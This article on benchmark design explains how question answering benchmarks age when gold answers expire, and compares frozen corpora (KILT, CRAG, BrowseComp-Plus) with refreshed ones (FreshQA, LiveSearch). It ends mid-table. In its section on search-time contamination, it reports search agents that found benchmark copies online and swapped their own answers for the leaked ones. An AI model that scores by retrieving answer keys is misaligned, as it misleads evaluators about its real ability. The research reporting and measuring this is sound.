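# Fixed-snapshot and continually refreshed benchmarks for question answering

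## What these benchmarks measure and why their answers expire

A question answering benchmark is a standard test of how well computer systems answer questions in ordinary language. Its builder collects questions, stores a correct answer to each and publishes the set, so that research groups can compare the percentage of questions that different systems answer correctly. Most of these systems are now language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, working either alone or with a search engine. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical benchmark, OpenAI's SimpleQA. It has 4,326 short questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the stored answer is Michio Sugeno.

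That answer will not change, but for most countries the stored answer to "Who is the head of government of X?" holds for a few years and then becomes false, though the question still makes sense. A benchmark with many such questions gradually becomes a test of what was true when its builder last checked the answers.

An *item* is a test question with its stored answer and any accompanying evidence or date. The *gold answer* is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, which need not be the true one. A benchmark's *answer key* is the set of all its gold answers on a given date. A *snapshot* is a copy of a source or an answer key, saved on one date and left unchanged.

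### Marking an answer

The simplest method is exact match. A program removes small differences such as capital letters and punctuation, then gives the point only if the system's answer is identical to the gold answer. This takes little computing and anyone can repeat it, but it rejects many good answers, such as "38 years" when the gold answer is "38". *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) is a dataset of questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. Zhang and Choi answered 100 of its time-related questions themselves and scored only 57 percent. Some of the loss came from ambiguous questions, and some came from differences in format, such as "July 5, 1945" and "5 July 1945".

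Many benchmark builders now use a second language model, the judge, to mark answers. The judge for SimpleQA compares the system's answer with the gold answer and labels it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". One item asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the gold answer is Wout Weghorst. A full sentence about Weghorst's goals is marked correct, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is marked incorrect, and "I don't know" is marked not attempted. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared exact match and model judges with human markers on 1,288 answers from eight models. The correlation with the human verdicts, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 (a score for shared words) and 0.85 for the best of three judges.

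That 0.85 applies only to items with correct gold answers, though. Ho and colleagues drew 200 items and removed those with a wrong gold answer, which left 161. A judge compares an answer with the gold answer, not with current facts, so a better judge doesn't fix the scoring of an item whose gold answer has expired.

### Memory and search

A language model without access to documents or the web answers from memory, using what its parameters retained from the training text. Researchers call this the closed-book setting, and the share of questions the model answers correctly in it is its *no-search accuracy*. A retrieval system first searches a *corpus*, the collection of documents available to it, and gives the passages it finds to the model along with the question. The corpus may be a few million saved encyclopedia articles or the whole live web.

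*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests answering from memory and answering with search separately, with different questions for each. The gap between two models depends heavily on the test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent from memory and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 percent. With search, they scored 83.8 and 73.2 percent.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in what it can look up during the test. It makes a score harder to interpret in either setting. A contaminated model can reproduce an expired gold answer and be marked correct.

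### Four dates in one question

Suppose A led the government of X until the end of June and B has led it since 1 July. How the item about X is marked then depends on four dates: the date of the answer key, when someone last checked the gold answer; the date of the corpus; the model's *training cutoff*, after which its training data contains little or nothing; and the date of the test, when the system receives the question. Each of these can fall on either side of 1 July. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of question answering that involves time, organizes the field around the time of the corpus, of the question and of the model. Marking also depends on the date of the answer key.

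| Date of the key | Date of the memory or corpus behind the answer | Date of the test | System's answer | Mark | Is the mark fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | August | September | B | wrong | No: a true answer loses the point |
| January | January | September | A | right | No: an outdated answer earns the point |
| September | January | September | A | wrong | Yes, but the fault may lie in the corpus |
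| September | January | January | A | wrong | No: the answer was true when the system gave it |

When an answer key is out of date, a system loses points for current answers and gains them for outdated ones, so the key can reverse the ranking of two systems as well as lower their scores. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark that lists China as the world's most populated country. A model that correctly answered India in 2025 lost the point. An answer key can also be older than the benchmark itself, as SelfAware took questions from datasets that were already several years old.

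If the answer key is current, it is fair to mark the outdated answer A wrong, but the mark does not show why the system gave A. The model may have an early training cutoff, or the supplied documents may stop in January. If the documents stop in January, the builder has set a question whose answer in those documents is out of date, and a system can pass only by ignoring them.

The case in the last row arises when a research group stores a system's answers and marks them months later against a newer key. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (*FreshLLMs*, 2023) ask users of their benchmark, FreshQA, to take the latest version and run the test as close as possible to that version's release. They also point out that an outdated answer can become correct again. When they wrote, *Succession* had won the most recent Emmy for best drama and had also won in 2020, so a model with training data up to 2021 could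 be right by luck. Similarly, if A returns to office in X, every outdated model will get the item right.

The training cutoff is the hardest of these dates to pin down. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which can differ between sources of training text. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists three cutoff dates for OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B: July 2024 as declared by OpenAI, September 2023 as the end of reliable knowledge in the benchmark's tests, and September 2021 as the model's answer when asked. A builder who needs a safe limit can use the model's release date, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends. Even that date fails if the developer later adds newer facts to the instructions the model receives with every question.

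The training cutoff still matters when a system can search. In 2021 Zhang and Choi gave a retrieval system questions whose answers had changed since 2018. It answered 7.2 percent of them correctly with a Wikipedia snapshot from December 2018, and only 11.5 percent with one from February 2021. On questions with unchanged answers it scored about 27 percent with either snapshot. Much larger models have since replaced that system, but *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that outdated passages next to the current one lowered the performance of mainstream models by at least 20 percent. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the queries of recent search agents, systems that plan and run a series of searches. More than half of the queries started from something the model had produced rather than from a page it had retrieved. Because a model's memory still influences its searches, the record of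 a search test should include the training cutoff too.

### The formal definition of time dependence

Zhang and Choi define the questions at risk precisely. Write *a*(*q*, *t*) for the correct answer to question *q* when someone asks it at date *t*. The question is *time-dependent* if two dates *t*₁ and *t*₂ exist for which

*a*(*q*, *t*₁) ≠ *a*(*q*, *t*₂).

The original definition covers places as well as dates, and it excludes questions that make no sense at the given date, such as who ran Google before it existed.

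The definition is broad enough to cover both a share price that moves every minute and the capital of Kazakhstan, which has changed but does not change often. A gold answer has expired only if *a*(*q*, *t*) differs between the date of the key and the date of the test, and a question can be time-dependent for decades without meeting that condition. Two different answers prove that a question is time-dependent, but no amount of checking can prove that it isn't, because the answer may change in the future. The human raters who checked the search questions for Cheng and colleagues therefore had to forecast whether each answer was likely to change in the next five years. The builders kept only the questions whose answers all three raters considered unlikely to change.

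A benchmark builder can keep an answer from expiring by writing a date into the question. Ouyang and colleagues call "Who is the President of the USA?" a present-anchored question and "Who was the President of the USA in 2023?" a time-situated one. Only the answer to the present-anchored question can expire. Wei and colleagues also wanted lasting answers, but they banned the bare tag "as of 2023" as contrived and asked their writers for natural detail, such as the season of a television series. Both methods limit what the benchmark tests, since a question about 2023 doesn't test whether a system can find out who is president today.

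### Three parts to freeze or refresh

The builder of a benchmark can freeze or change its corpus, questions and gold answers independently. A *refresh* is any scheduled change to one of these three parts. *Re-annotation* is rechecking an existing item and correcting its gold answer or label.

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) ties everything to a Wikipedia snapshot from 1 August 2019. FreshQA keeps its 600 questions while people update the answers. In *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a program recomputes the answers to financial questions every day. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) write new questions for *LiveNewsBench* from recent news each quarter. HoH changes all three parts as new monthly copies of Wikipedia come out.

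| Benchmark | Corpus | Questions | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KILT, Petroni and colleagues | frozen | frozen | frozen |
| FACTS Search, Cheng and colleagues | live web | frozen | frozen |
| FreshQA, Vu and colleagues | live web | frozen | updated by hand |
| LiveSearch, Wang and colleagues | live web | frozen | recomputed by program |
| LiveNewsBench, Zhang and colleagues | live web | new each quarter | new with the questions |
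| HoH, Ouyang and colleagues | refreshed monthly | added monthly | updated monthly |

Pairing a live corpus with frozen answers, as FACTS Search does, is safe only because raters forecast that the answers would hold for five years. Without that forecast, the system could find B on the web while the answer key still has A. The table has no row for a frozen corpus with updated answers. Builders would rarely want that combination, because the key would include facts that are not in the documents.

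A benchmark can add new questions without including any whose answers change. Zhang and colleagues tell the model that drafts their questions to avoid any whose answer may change over time. Their benchmark tests whether a system can find out about a recent event. Unlike the question about X, it does not test whether the system notices that an old fact is out of date.

### The choice as Zhang and Choi put it

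In the related-work section of their 2021 paper, Zhang and Choi briefly suggested finding the time-dependent facts in existing benchmarks and continuously updating them, then added that building on a fixed snapshot, as KILT does, "can be a viable alternative". They did not argue there for one over the other. They also mentioned collecting questions dynamically, but did not distinguish this from updating old answers. Wang and colleagues later distinguished the two, observing that the live benchmarks most similar to their own LiveSearch refresh the set of questions, whereas LiveSearch keeps the questions and refreshes the answers.

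People who freeze a benchmark want comparisons that others can repeat. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* from BrowseComp, OpenAI's collection of hard web-search questions. They objected that BrowseComp is usually run with a commercial search engine, which changes from day to day and whose workings are hidden, so when two groups report different scores, nobody can tell whether the model or the search engine made the difference. They kept 830 of the questions and supplied a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents, so that a researcher can change one component and keep the rest the same.

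People refresh benchmarks to measure what a system can find out now. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model answered 44.5 percent of the original BrowseComp questions correctly without tools, given four attempts at each. Without search, every model scored below 2 percent on 335 new questions that rely on facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. A high score on the new questions therefore has to come mostly from searching.

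Some builders try to keep their benchmarks current while making the scoring repeatable. Wang and colleagues save a dated snapshot of each day's answer key and record which snapshot each score used, so anyone can later mark the same answers against the same key. But the web that the agents searched that day is harder to save, and a system tested a month later will search a different version of it.

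## Building a benchmark on a frozen snapshot

A frozen benchmark includes a saved copy of the documents as well as the questions and answer key, so that a system tested next year searches the same material as one tested today. Building the benchmark takes five steps.

1. Choose a source and a date. A complete copy of Wikipedia is free and easy to cite. Pages saved from a search engine are closer to what a user would find, and a corpus collected around the questions is small and cheap to search.
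2. Find the evidence for each item in the saved copy. This is easy if the questions come from that copy. With older questions, the builder has to locate passages that somebody else marked in a different version.
3. Check that the evidence supports the gold answer. A program can compare texts quickly, while people are slower but better at judging whether a passage really answers the question.
4. Decide what to do with items that fail the check: repair them, drop them, or keep them for training only.
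5. Publish everything under a version name. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OKBench*, a system that writes quiz questions from the day's news, give each release a signature. It contains the name and settings of the model that wrote the questions, the time of writing and a random code. Anyone who reports a score should cite the signature and share the snapshot.

### Eleven datasets on one copy of Wikipedia

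KILT combines eleven datasets for five tasks, including question answering, fact checking and dialogue. The datasets originally used different versions of Wikipedia, so testing one system on all of them required preparing several document collections. Petroni and colleagues moved them all to the Wikipedia snapshot of 1 August 2019, which has 5.9 million articles.

Each item came with the passages its original builders used as evidence. For every passage, a program looks up the page in the 2019 copy, following Wikipedia's redirects if the title has changed. It then scans the page for the stretch of text most similar to the old passage and stores that stretch as the new evidence, with a similarity score. If any passage behind an answer scores below 0.5, the program removes that answer from the development and test sets, but not from the training sets.

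The similarity score is BLEU, a measure from 2002 for comparing machine translations with human ones. It is based on the shares of single words, word pairs, triples and four-word sequences in one text that also occur in the other. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ for these four shares, the standard formula is

BLEU = *b* × ⁴√(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄),

where *b* is a penalty that falls below 1 when the scored text is shorter than the reference. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

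The filter removed 18 percent of the evaluation data on average, excluding entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to its Wikipedia page. The fact-checking dataset FEVER lost 27.7 percent of its test set, HotpotQA 23.4 percent, Natural Questions 15.6 percent, TriviaQA 14.4 percent and the dialogue dataset Wizard of Wikipedia 11.4 percent. FEVER used the oldest copy of Wikipedia, so its text had the most time to change. HotpotQA probably lost so many items because its questions need 2.4 passages on average, and one bad match removes an item. If passages failed to match independently, a 23 percent loss of items would mean that only about 10 percent of passages had failed.

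BLEU measures how much of the wording survives an edit, so it can miss a changed fact. For example, the evidence for the question about the head of government of X might be a 20-word sentence with A's name in the middle. If an editor replaces A with B, 19 of 20 words still match, along with 17 of 19 pairs, 15 of 18 triples and 13 of 17 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of 0.86. The item passes easily, although its gold answer is still A and its evidence now contains B. Conversely, an editor who rewrites a paragraph about a medieval battle can push an item below 0.5 without changing any facts.

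Some of the datasets are partly protected against this. The evidence in Natural Questions includes the short answer and the paragraph around it, and the evidence in TriviaQA is the answer alone, so the program has to find A's name on the page. But a page about the government of X will probably still list A among its former leaders.

So the filter favours facts on pages that editors leave alone. Such pages probably contain fewer changing facts, because a change in the world tends to bring edits. The size of the effect is unknown, since Petroni and colleagues did not count how many of the removed items had a changed answer. They had people check the Natural Questions items that passed the automatic filter, and removed another 8 percent because the snapshot could not answer them. The filter does not seem to have made the questions much easier. A retrieval system scored 42.6 percent on the filtered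 development set, compared with 41.5 percent reported earlier on the original questions.

Petroni and colleagues also had to drop one of FEVER's three labels. It marks claims on which Wikipedia has too little information, so there is no passage to look for in the new copy. Every item in KILT therefore has an answer in the snapshot, and the benchmark cannot test whether a system detects that the documents contain no answer.

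### Keeping a frozen answer true

A question in the present tense refers to the day someone asks it, even if the corpus was saved earlier. The most direct remedy is to put a date in the question. In the part of the FACTS benchmark that tests memory, Cheng and colleagues require a date for any fact that can change.

Adding a date to a question can make it look current without making the answer depend on the date. Li and colleagues had people check 200 of their machine-written questions, and about 8 percent failed. One asked on what date Pope Francis was admitted to hospital "as of March 22, 2025", which the checkers found ambiguous. Another asked which streaming service is associated with the series *Severance*, also "as of" a day in March 2025, though anyone could have answered it from much older knowledge. Even a well-made dated question doesn't test whether a system treats an undated question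 as being about today.

The builder can also leave the question's wording unchanged and store a date with it. The system receives both, and the gold answer is the one that was correct on that date. StreamingQA (2022) works this way, and Li and colleagues describe it as 36,800 question-answer pairs in chronological order over years of news, with no further updates. The questions stay natural, and the same wording can have different answers on different dates. However, "today" in such a test is a past date, so a newer model has to ignore what it knows about later events, which no real user would ask of it. If a research group forgets to pass on the dates, many gold answers also become wrong.

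OpenAI's SimpleQA accepts only questions whose answers should never change. Some questions need an added detail, such as the season of a television series, to meet this rule. Wei and colleagues used a language model to flag unsuitable drafts, which went back to their writers. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer and said whether the answer would stay the same over time. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second person did not consider it timeless. Every question also had to be answerable by 31 December 2023, so that the test is equally fair to all models with training data up to that day.

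A fixed answer key can still contain errors. When a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, 56 answers did not match the key. Half of these mismatches were mistakes by that person or the automatic marker. The other 28 came from problems in the data, which puts the dataset's error rate at about 3 percent. The most common problems were ambiguous questions, reputable sources that disagree, and questions with more than one right answer.

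Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They kept only one question per source page and removed near-duplicates, which included a group of 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They dropped another 809 questions because the source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. Balancing the topics left 1,218 questions, and they removed 145 of these (12 percent) because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous.

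That 12 percent is not a fair estimate of the error rate in the original SimpleQA, because whenever Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred one that three leading models had all answered wrongly. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but a question that every model gets "wrong" is also more likely to have a wrong gold answer. A builder who selects for difficulty should therefore check the gold answers again afterwards, as they did.

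They also found that numerical answers need a tolerance. The gold answer for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and the revised item accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. When they added such ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

The answers in a benchmark like SimpleQA can go for years without updates, but the benchmark has no questions about things that change. A model with a 2024 training cutoff could therefore get the same score as one with a 2026 cutoff.

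### Saving the search results

CRAG, a benchmark for retrieval systems from Meta, includes questions whose answers change, such as "who acted in Ang Lee's latest movie?" and requests for share prices, but saves a fixed set of evidence for answering them. To build it, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) typed each of the 4,409 questions into a search engine and saved up to 50 of the resulting web pages, about 220,000 in total. They also built a database of 2.6 million people, companies and other entities that a system can query. For the questions with the fastest-changing answers, they saved the pages and the database when they posed the question. Each item records the time of the query, so the question, answer and evidence all belong to the same moment, and a share price from 2024 can still be marked fairly years later.

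Saved search results don't always contain the answer. Yang and colleagues checked whether the saved pages included the one that supplied the gold answer. If not, a language model judged whether the other pages were sufficient. By this estimate, all 50 pages together cover 85 percent of the questions and the top five cover 69 percent. The gaps are partly useful because they test whether a system recognizes when the pages don't help. CRAG deducts a point for a wrong answer but nothing for "I don't know."

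This design's main omission is the search itself. The builders chose the query for every question, so a system cannot try its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest pooling all 220,000 pages into one searchable corpus.

### A fixed corpus for search agents

Current search agents write their own queries. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question on BrowseComp, so 50 pages saved from a single query would not be enough for it. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed corpus, to solve this problem.

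BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with answers, but its builders did not publish any sources. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for web pages that support every clue. The model gave no usable evidence for 124 questions, and another 137 were dropped because a program could not download one of the cited pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the text that supports each clue, and if something was missing they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. About two-thirds of the original set, 830 questions, passed.

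A corpus containing only evidence would be too easy to search, so Chen and colleagues added documents that look relevant but don't help. A language model split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team saved up to 100 Google results for each query. The finished corpus has an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 76 misleading ones per question.

A fixed corpus lets researchers change the search component while keeping the same model. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares texts by meaning. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of five models from 2025 answered correctly.

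| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

Changing the search component shifts scores by 10 to 21 points and can reverse a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 with BM25 but clearly loses to it with the neural method. With Google search on the live web, GPT-5 scored 59.9 percent, between its two scores on the fixed corpus.

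BrowseComp-Plus has about 100,000 documents, very few compared with the web, so its results might not hold for a larger corpus. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested this by adding general web pages until the corpus had 9.8 million documents. They concluded that the comparison between search methods did not change. The methods did stay in the same order, but with the model Qwen3-32B, the neural method's lead over BM25 fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. They ran this test on only two weak models, which answered no more than about 10 percent of the questions correctly on either corpus. BrowseComp-Plus seems safe to use for ranking search methods, but less reliable for predicting how much they will differ on the open web.

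Another worry is that every document was added to the corpus because of some question. *CMASS* (2026) avoids this by moving questions from BrowseComp-Plus and other benchmarks onto ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia assembled for training language models. Its index takes up 559 gigabytes, which a university group can handle. The drawback is the same as in KILT, because a question survives only if the new corpus contains evidence for each of its steps. Research groups now use several such corpora side by side. *CORE* (2026), for example, reports tests of search agents on BrowseComp-Plus, on the version of it that uses ClimbMix, and on 232 BrowseComp questions paired with a copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2023.

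### What a builder gains and gives up

Besides being repeatable, tests on a frozen benchmark are cheap to rerun, because a local index replaces a paid search service. Researchers can also trace errors because they know which documents an agent should have found, which nobody knows on the live web. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4 percent when it had to search. People checked the remaining 6.5 percent and confirmed that the documents contained the answers. So most of this model's failures came from not finding the evidence, and only a few from misreading it.

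A fixed corpus also allows experiments that would be impossible on the web, such as removing the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* describes a test in which six models searched BrowseComp-Plus after the researchers had deleted every document that supports the right answer. Given four attempts per question, the models found the answer for 6.2 percent of the questions on average, compared with 26.1 percent without search. The models apparently had many answers in memory but abandoned them after searching. The result is somewhat less surprising given that Chen and colleagues had picked the remaining documents to be misleading, but a good agent should still keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing useful.

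A benchmark built on a frozen snapshot cannot test current knowledge. A system that has no information from after the snapshot can get full marks, and an agent gets no credit for being able to find more recent news. This is acceptable for comparing search methods, but it is a serious gap when testing whether a product gives people up-to-date answers.

Frozen questions also get easier as models learn more. In the 24 combinations of models and older benchmarks that *LiveBrowseComp* covers, models without any tools solved between 20 and 62 percent of the questions within four attempts. Chen and colleagues suspect that o3 and GPT-5 saw BrowseComp during training, because these two models were far more accurate without search than the others tested. But a model may also know the underlying facts without having seen the test. No-search accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations, though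 in either case the question no longer tests search. Benchmark builders should therefore measure no-search accuracy for each new model and report it next to every search score.

### Benchmark answers on the web

An agent on the live web can also get a frozen question right by finding the question and its answer online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked the logs of three agents from the search company Perplexity to see how often they had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from a popular site for sharing datasets. This happened for about 3.4 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and for about 1 percent in SimpleQA. In some logs, the agent worked out its own answer and then replaced it with the one it had found.

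Han and colleagues tested whether the copies helped by blocking the site and rerunning the same questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percent. For Humanity's Last Exam as a whole, that is around half a percentage point, so copies on this one site account for very little of the accuracy gained from search, though they may still change the order of systems with close scores. The effect of copies elsewhere is harder to measure. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could use only pages from before a benchmark's release, but this limit removes legitimate evidence as well as leaked answers.

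Later work found far more exposure in older benchmarks. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of medical questions and checked the content of pages that agents opened on any site. The agent found answers online for almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions from 2022. Exam questions like these circulate widely on study sites and forums. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam-based set.

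Scores may rise little even when exposure is high. Gemini answered 99 percent of those 100 questions correctly with search and 97 percent without it, so the leaked answers could have helped little. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflates scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This estimate is weak because it compares questions with and without signs of leakage and assumes they are equally difficult. The agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149, which could raise the score by 2 points at most. The blocking experiment by Han and colleagues is better evidence because it compares the same questions with and without the leak.

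A benchmark builder can keep the answers private. Petroni and colleagues did not publish KILT's test sets, and research groups upload their systems' answers to a server for marking. This works less well if the questions come from public pages. Wang and colleagues used PubMedQA, a set of questions based on research abstracts, to test an agent that searches medical literature, and they counted the answer as leaked for 78 percent of the questions. But a good search system is also supposed to find the article behind a question.

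A fixed corpus prevents this kind of lookup as long as the builder keeps copies of the benchmark out of it, and Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection. However, a model that saw the answers in training can still give them without opening a document. This is a risk for BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers are public.

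## Finding the questions whose answers change

Most gold answers in an existing benchmark never change, so a builder who wants to keep it current can find the time-dependent questions and recheck only those. People label a sample of the questions, and a program classifies the rest. Each flagged question then needs an estimate of how soon its answer will change, so the builder knows when to recheck it.

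### Labels from people

For SituatedQA, Zhang and Choi asked crowdworkers to label 8,972 English questions from four older datasets. More than 60 percent came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. Three crowdworkers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether each question's answer depends on when someone asks it. A question counted as time-dependent if at least two of them answered "yes". Zhang and Choi discarded about 11 percent of the questions, such as "What are the measurements of a vintage oil can?", because all three crowdworkers disagreed or most answered "maybe".

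They measured the agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P* is the share of annotator pairs that gave a question the same label, averaged over all questions. *P*ₑ is the share expected to agree if annotators assigned labels at random, at the same overall rates. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

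Kappa for the time labels was 0.62. Suppose the annotators used only "yes" and "no" and chose "yes" 30 percent of the time. Random labels would then agree in 0.3² + 0.7² = 58 percent of pairs, and a kappa of 0.62 would mean that the annotators agreed in 0.58 + 0.62 × 0.42 = 84 percent. Agreement was lowest on MS MARCO, a set of search queries from Microsoft, where kappa was 0.45. Zhang and Choi attributed low agreement to vague questions, such as how much to trust friends, and to questions that need expert knowledge, such as what causes smog in China.

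A builder who sorts the questions in a finished benchmark should keep the "maybe" option, since it shows which ones are too vague to maintain. Dropping these questions or treating them as time-dependent is safer than treating them as stable.

### How many questions depend on time

The share varies widely between datasets. The table gives the percentage of individual labels of each kind in the training part of SituatedQA.

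| Source of the questions | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer in a table | 41.6 | 3.7 | 54.6 |
| WebQuestions | 29.9 | 10.4 | 59.9 |
| TyDi-QA, English part | 23.5 | 14.1 | 62.3 |
| MS MARCO | 13.6 | 26.4 | 60.0 |
| Natural Questions, answer in a paragraph | 11.1 | 15.6 | 73.3 |

Zhang and Choi estimate that roughly 16.5 percent of the questions in NQ-Open, the version of Natural Questions without supplied documents, have answers that depend on time or place. They put the time-dependent share at around 15 percent, so place adds little. The highest figure for a whole dataset is 30 percent, for WebQuestions.

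Questions whose answers are in a table are much more often time-dependent than other questions, probably because Wikipedia uses tables for subjects such as office holders, league results and episode lists. Zhang and Choi deliberately included more of these questions in SituatedQA, so 28 to 36 percent of the questions in each part are time-dependent. Because of this selection, those percentages are a poor guide to the share in a typical benchmark. A benchmark builder with little time could start with the items whose evidence is a table.

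AmbigQA (2020), an earlier study of ambiguous questions, found that only 13 percent were ambiguous because of time. Zhang and Choi give two reasons why this figure undercounts time-dependent questions. A question can depend on time and also be ambiguous in some other way that a date wouldn't resolve. People also often don't regard a time-dependent question as ambiguous. Someone who reads "Who is the CEO of Twitter?" assumes it means now and finds one answer. So researchers should ask annotators whether the answer changes, because asking whether the question is unclear will miss many time-dependent questions.

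A more recent count is close to the human labels. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries*, Lauriola (2026) used the language model Qwen3-235B to label 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The model labeled 18.8 percent of the MS MARCO sample as questions whose answers change. In SituatedQA, 18.5 percent of the human labels for MS MARCO were "yes", excluding the "maybe" labels. The two samples differ, so the match may be partly coincidence.

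### Sorting the remaining questions by program

In 2021, Zhang and Choi also trained a classifier on their labels. They used BERT-large, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and gave it only the text of the question. Three figures measure how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are time-dependent, recall is the share of time-dependent questions that the classifier flags, and F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

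| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 93.8 | 91.2 | 85.9 | 88.5 |
| People | 94.0 | 83.3 | 100 | 90.9 |

Zhang and Choi concluded that the classifier matches people, but the human figures come from new annotators who labelled only 50 questions. Judging by the percentages, 15 of the 50 were time-dependent, and people found all 15 and wrongly flagged three others. People who typically miss nearly a fifth of time-dependent questions could still find all 15 by luck, so the comparison is too small to show whether people or the classifier would miss more.

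Suppose a builder runs this classifier on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, of which 165 are time-dependent. Recall carries over directly, so the classifier finds 0.859 × 165 ≈ 142 of them and misses 23. The number of needless flags takes more work, because precision depends on how common time-dependent questions are. They made up 28 percent of the test set, so the calculation starts there:

1. Per 1,000 test questions, 280 are time-dependent and 720 are stable.
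2. The classifier finds 0.859 × 280 = 240.5 of the 280.
3. With a precision of 91.2 percent, it flags 240.5 / 0.912 = 263.7 questions in total, so 23.2 flags are needless.
4. That is 23.2 / 720 = 3.2 percent of the stable questions.
5. The builder's benchmark has 835 stable questions, and 3.2 percent of 835 is about 27.

The builder therefore gets 169 flagged questions, of which 142 are time-dependent. Precision has fallen from 91 to 84 percent, although the classifier is the same.

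The 27 needless flags are easy to fix. Someone looks up the answers, finds that they can't change and removes the flags. The 23 missed questions are the more serious error, because nobody will check them again, so the builder won't know when one of their answers expires. It makes sense to lower the classifier's threshold so that it flags more questions, even if precision falls.

The builder should also check a random sample of the 831 unflagged questions. If the classifier works as well as it did on SituatedQA, a sample of 100 will include about three time-dependent questions. Finding ten would suggest that the classifier doesn't suit this benchmark.

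### How language models do at the same task

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve general-purpose language models on questions people had asked a chat assistant. Linguists had labelled each question by whether its answer changes. The models saw ten labelled examples, then classified 1,270 test questions in seven languages. The score was a weighted F1, an average over both classes, so it is not comparable with the 88.5 for BERT-large.

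The best general models were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, with averages of about 0.87. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 0.81, and random guessing gives 0.64. Size did not reliably predict performance, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored lower than the 32-billion one. A small classifier that Pletenev and colleagues trained on 3,487 labelled questions scored 0.91, higher than all twelve general models. They also tested whether the models' uncertainty was higher for facts that change, which could make it possible to identify such questions without labelled data. The correlation was at most 0.35, too weak to use.

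Other tests had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues report 100 percent recall and 90 percent accuracy for the language-model filter in their study of ageing benchmarks. Lauriola checked 200 of Qwen3-235B's labels by hand and agreed with 82.5 percent of those on time sensitivity, compared with at least 93 percent of those that depend mainly on a question's wording. The check had only one annotator and used finer labels than "changing" or "stable". Still, Lauriola's explanation is plausible that the model cannot judge how an answer changes if it doesn't know the subject. A model that can search may therefore do better than one that sees only the question.

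All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well be better. The small trained classifier is still attractive for a large benchmark because it costs almost nothing to run. A builder who prefers a current language model can measure its recall on a few hundred human-labeled questions before using it on the rest.

### How fast answers change

A yes-or-no label doesn't tell the builder when to check an item again. Several benchmarks therefore sort questions by speed.

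| Benchmark | Classes, from fastest to slowest |
|---|---|
| FreshQA, Vu and colleagues | within a year or less; over several years; almost never |
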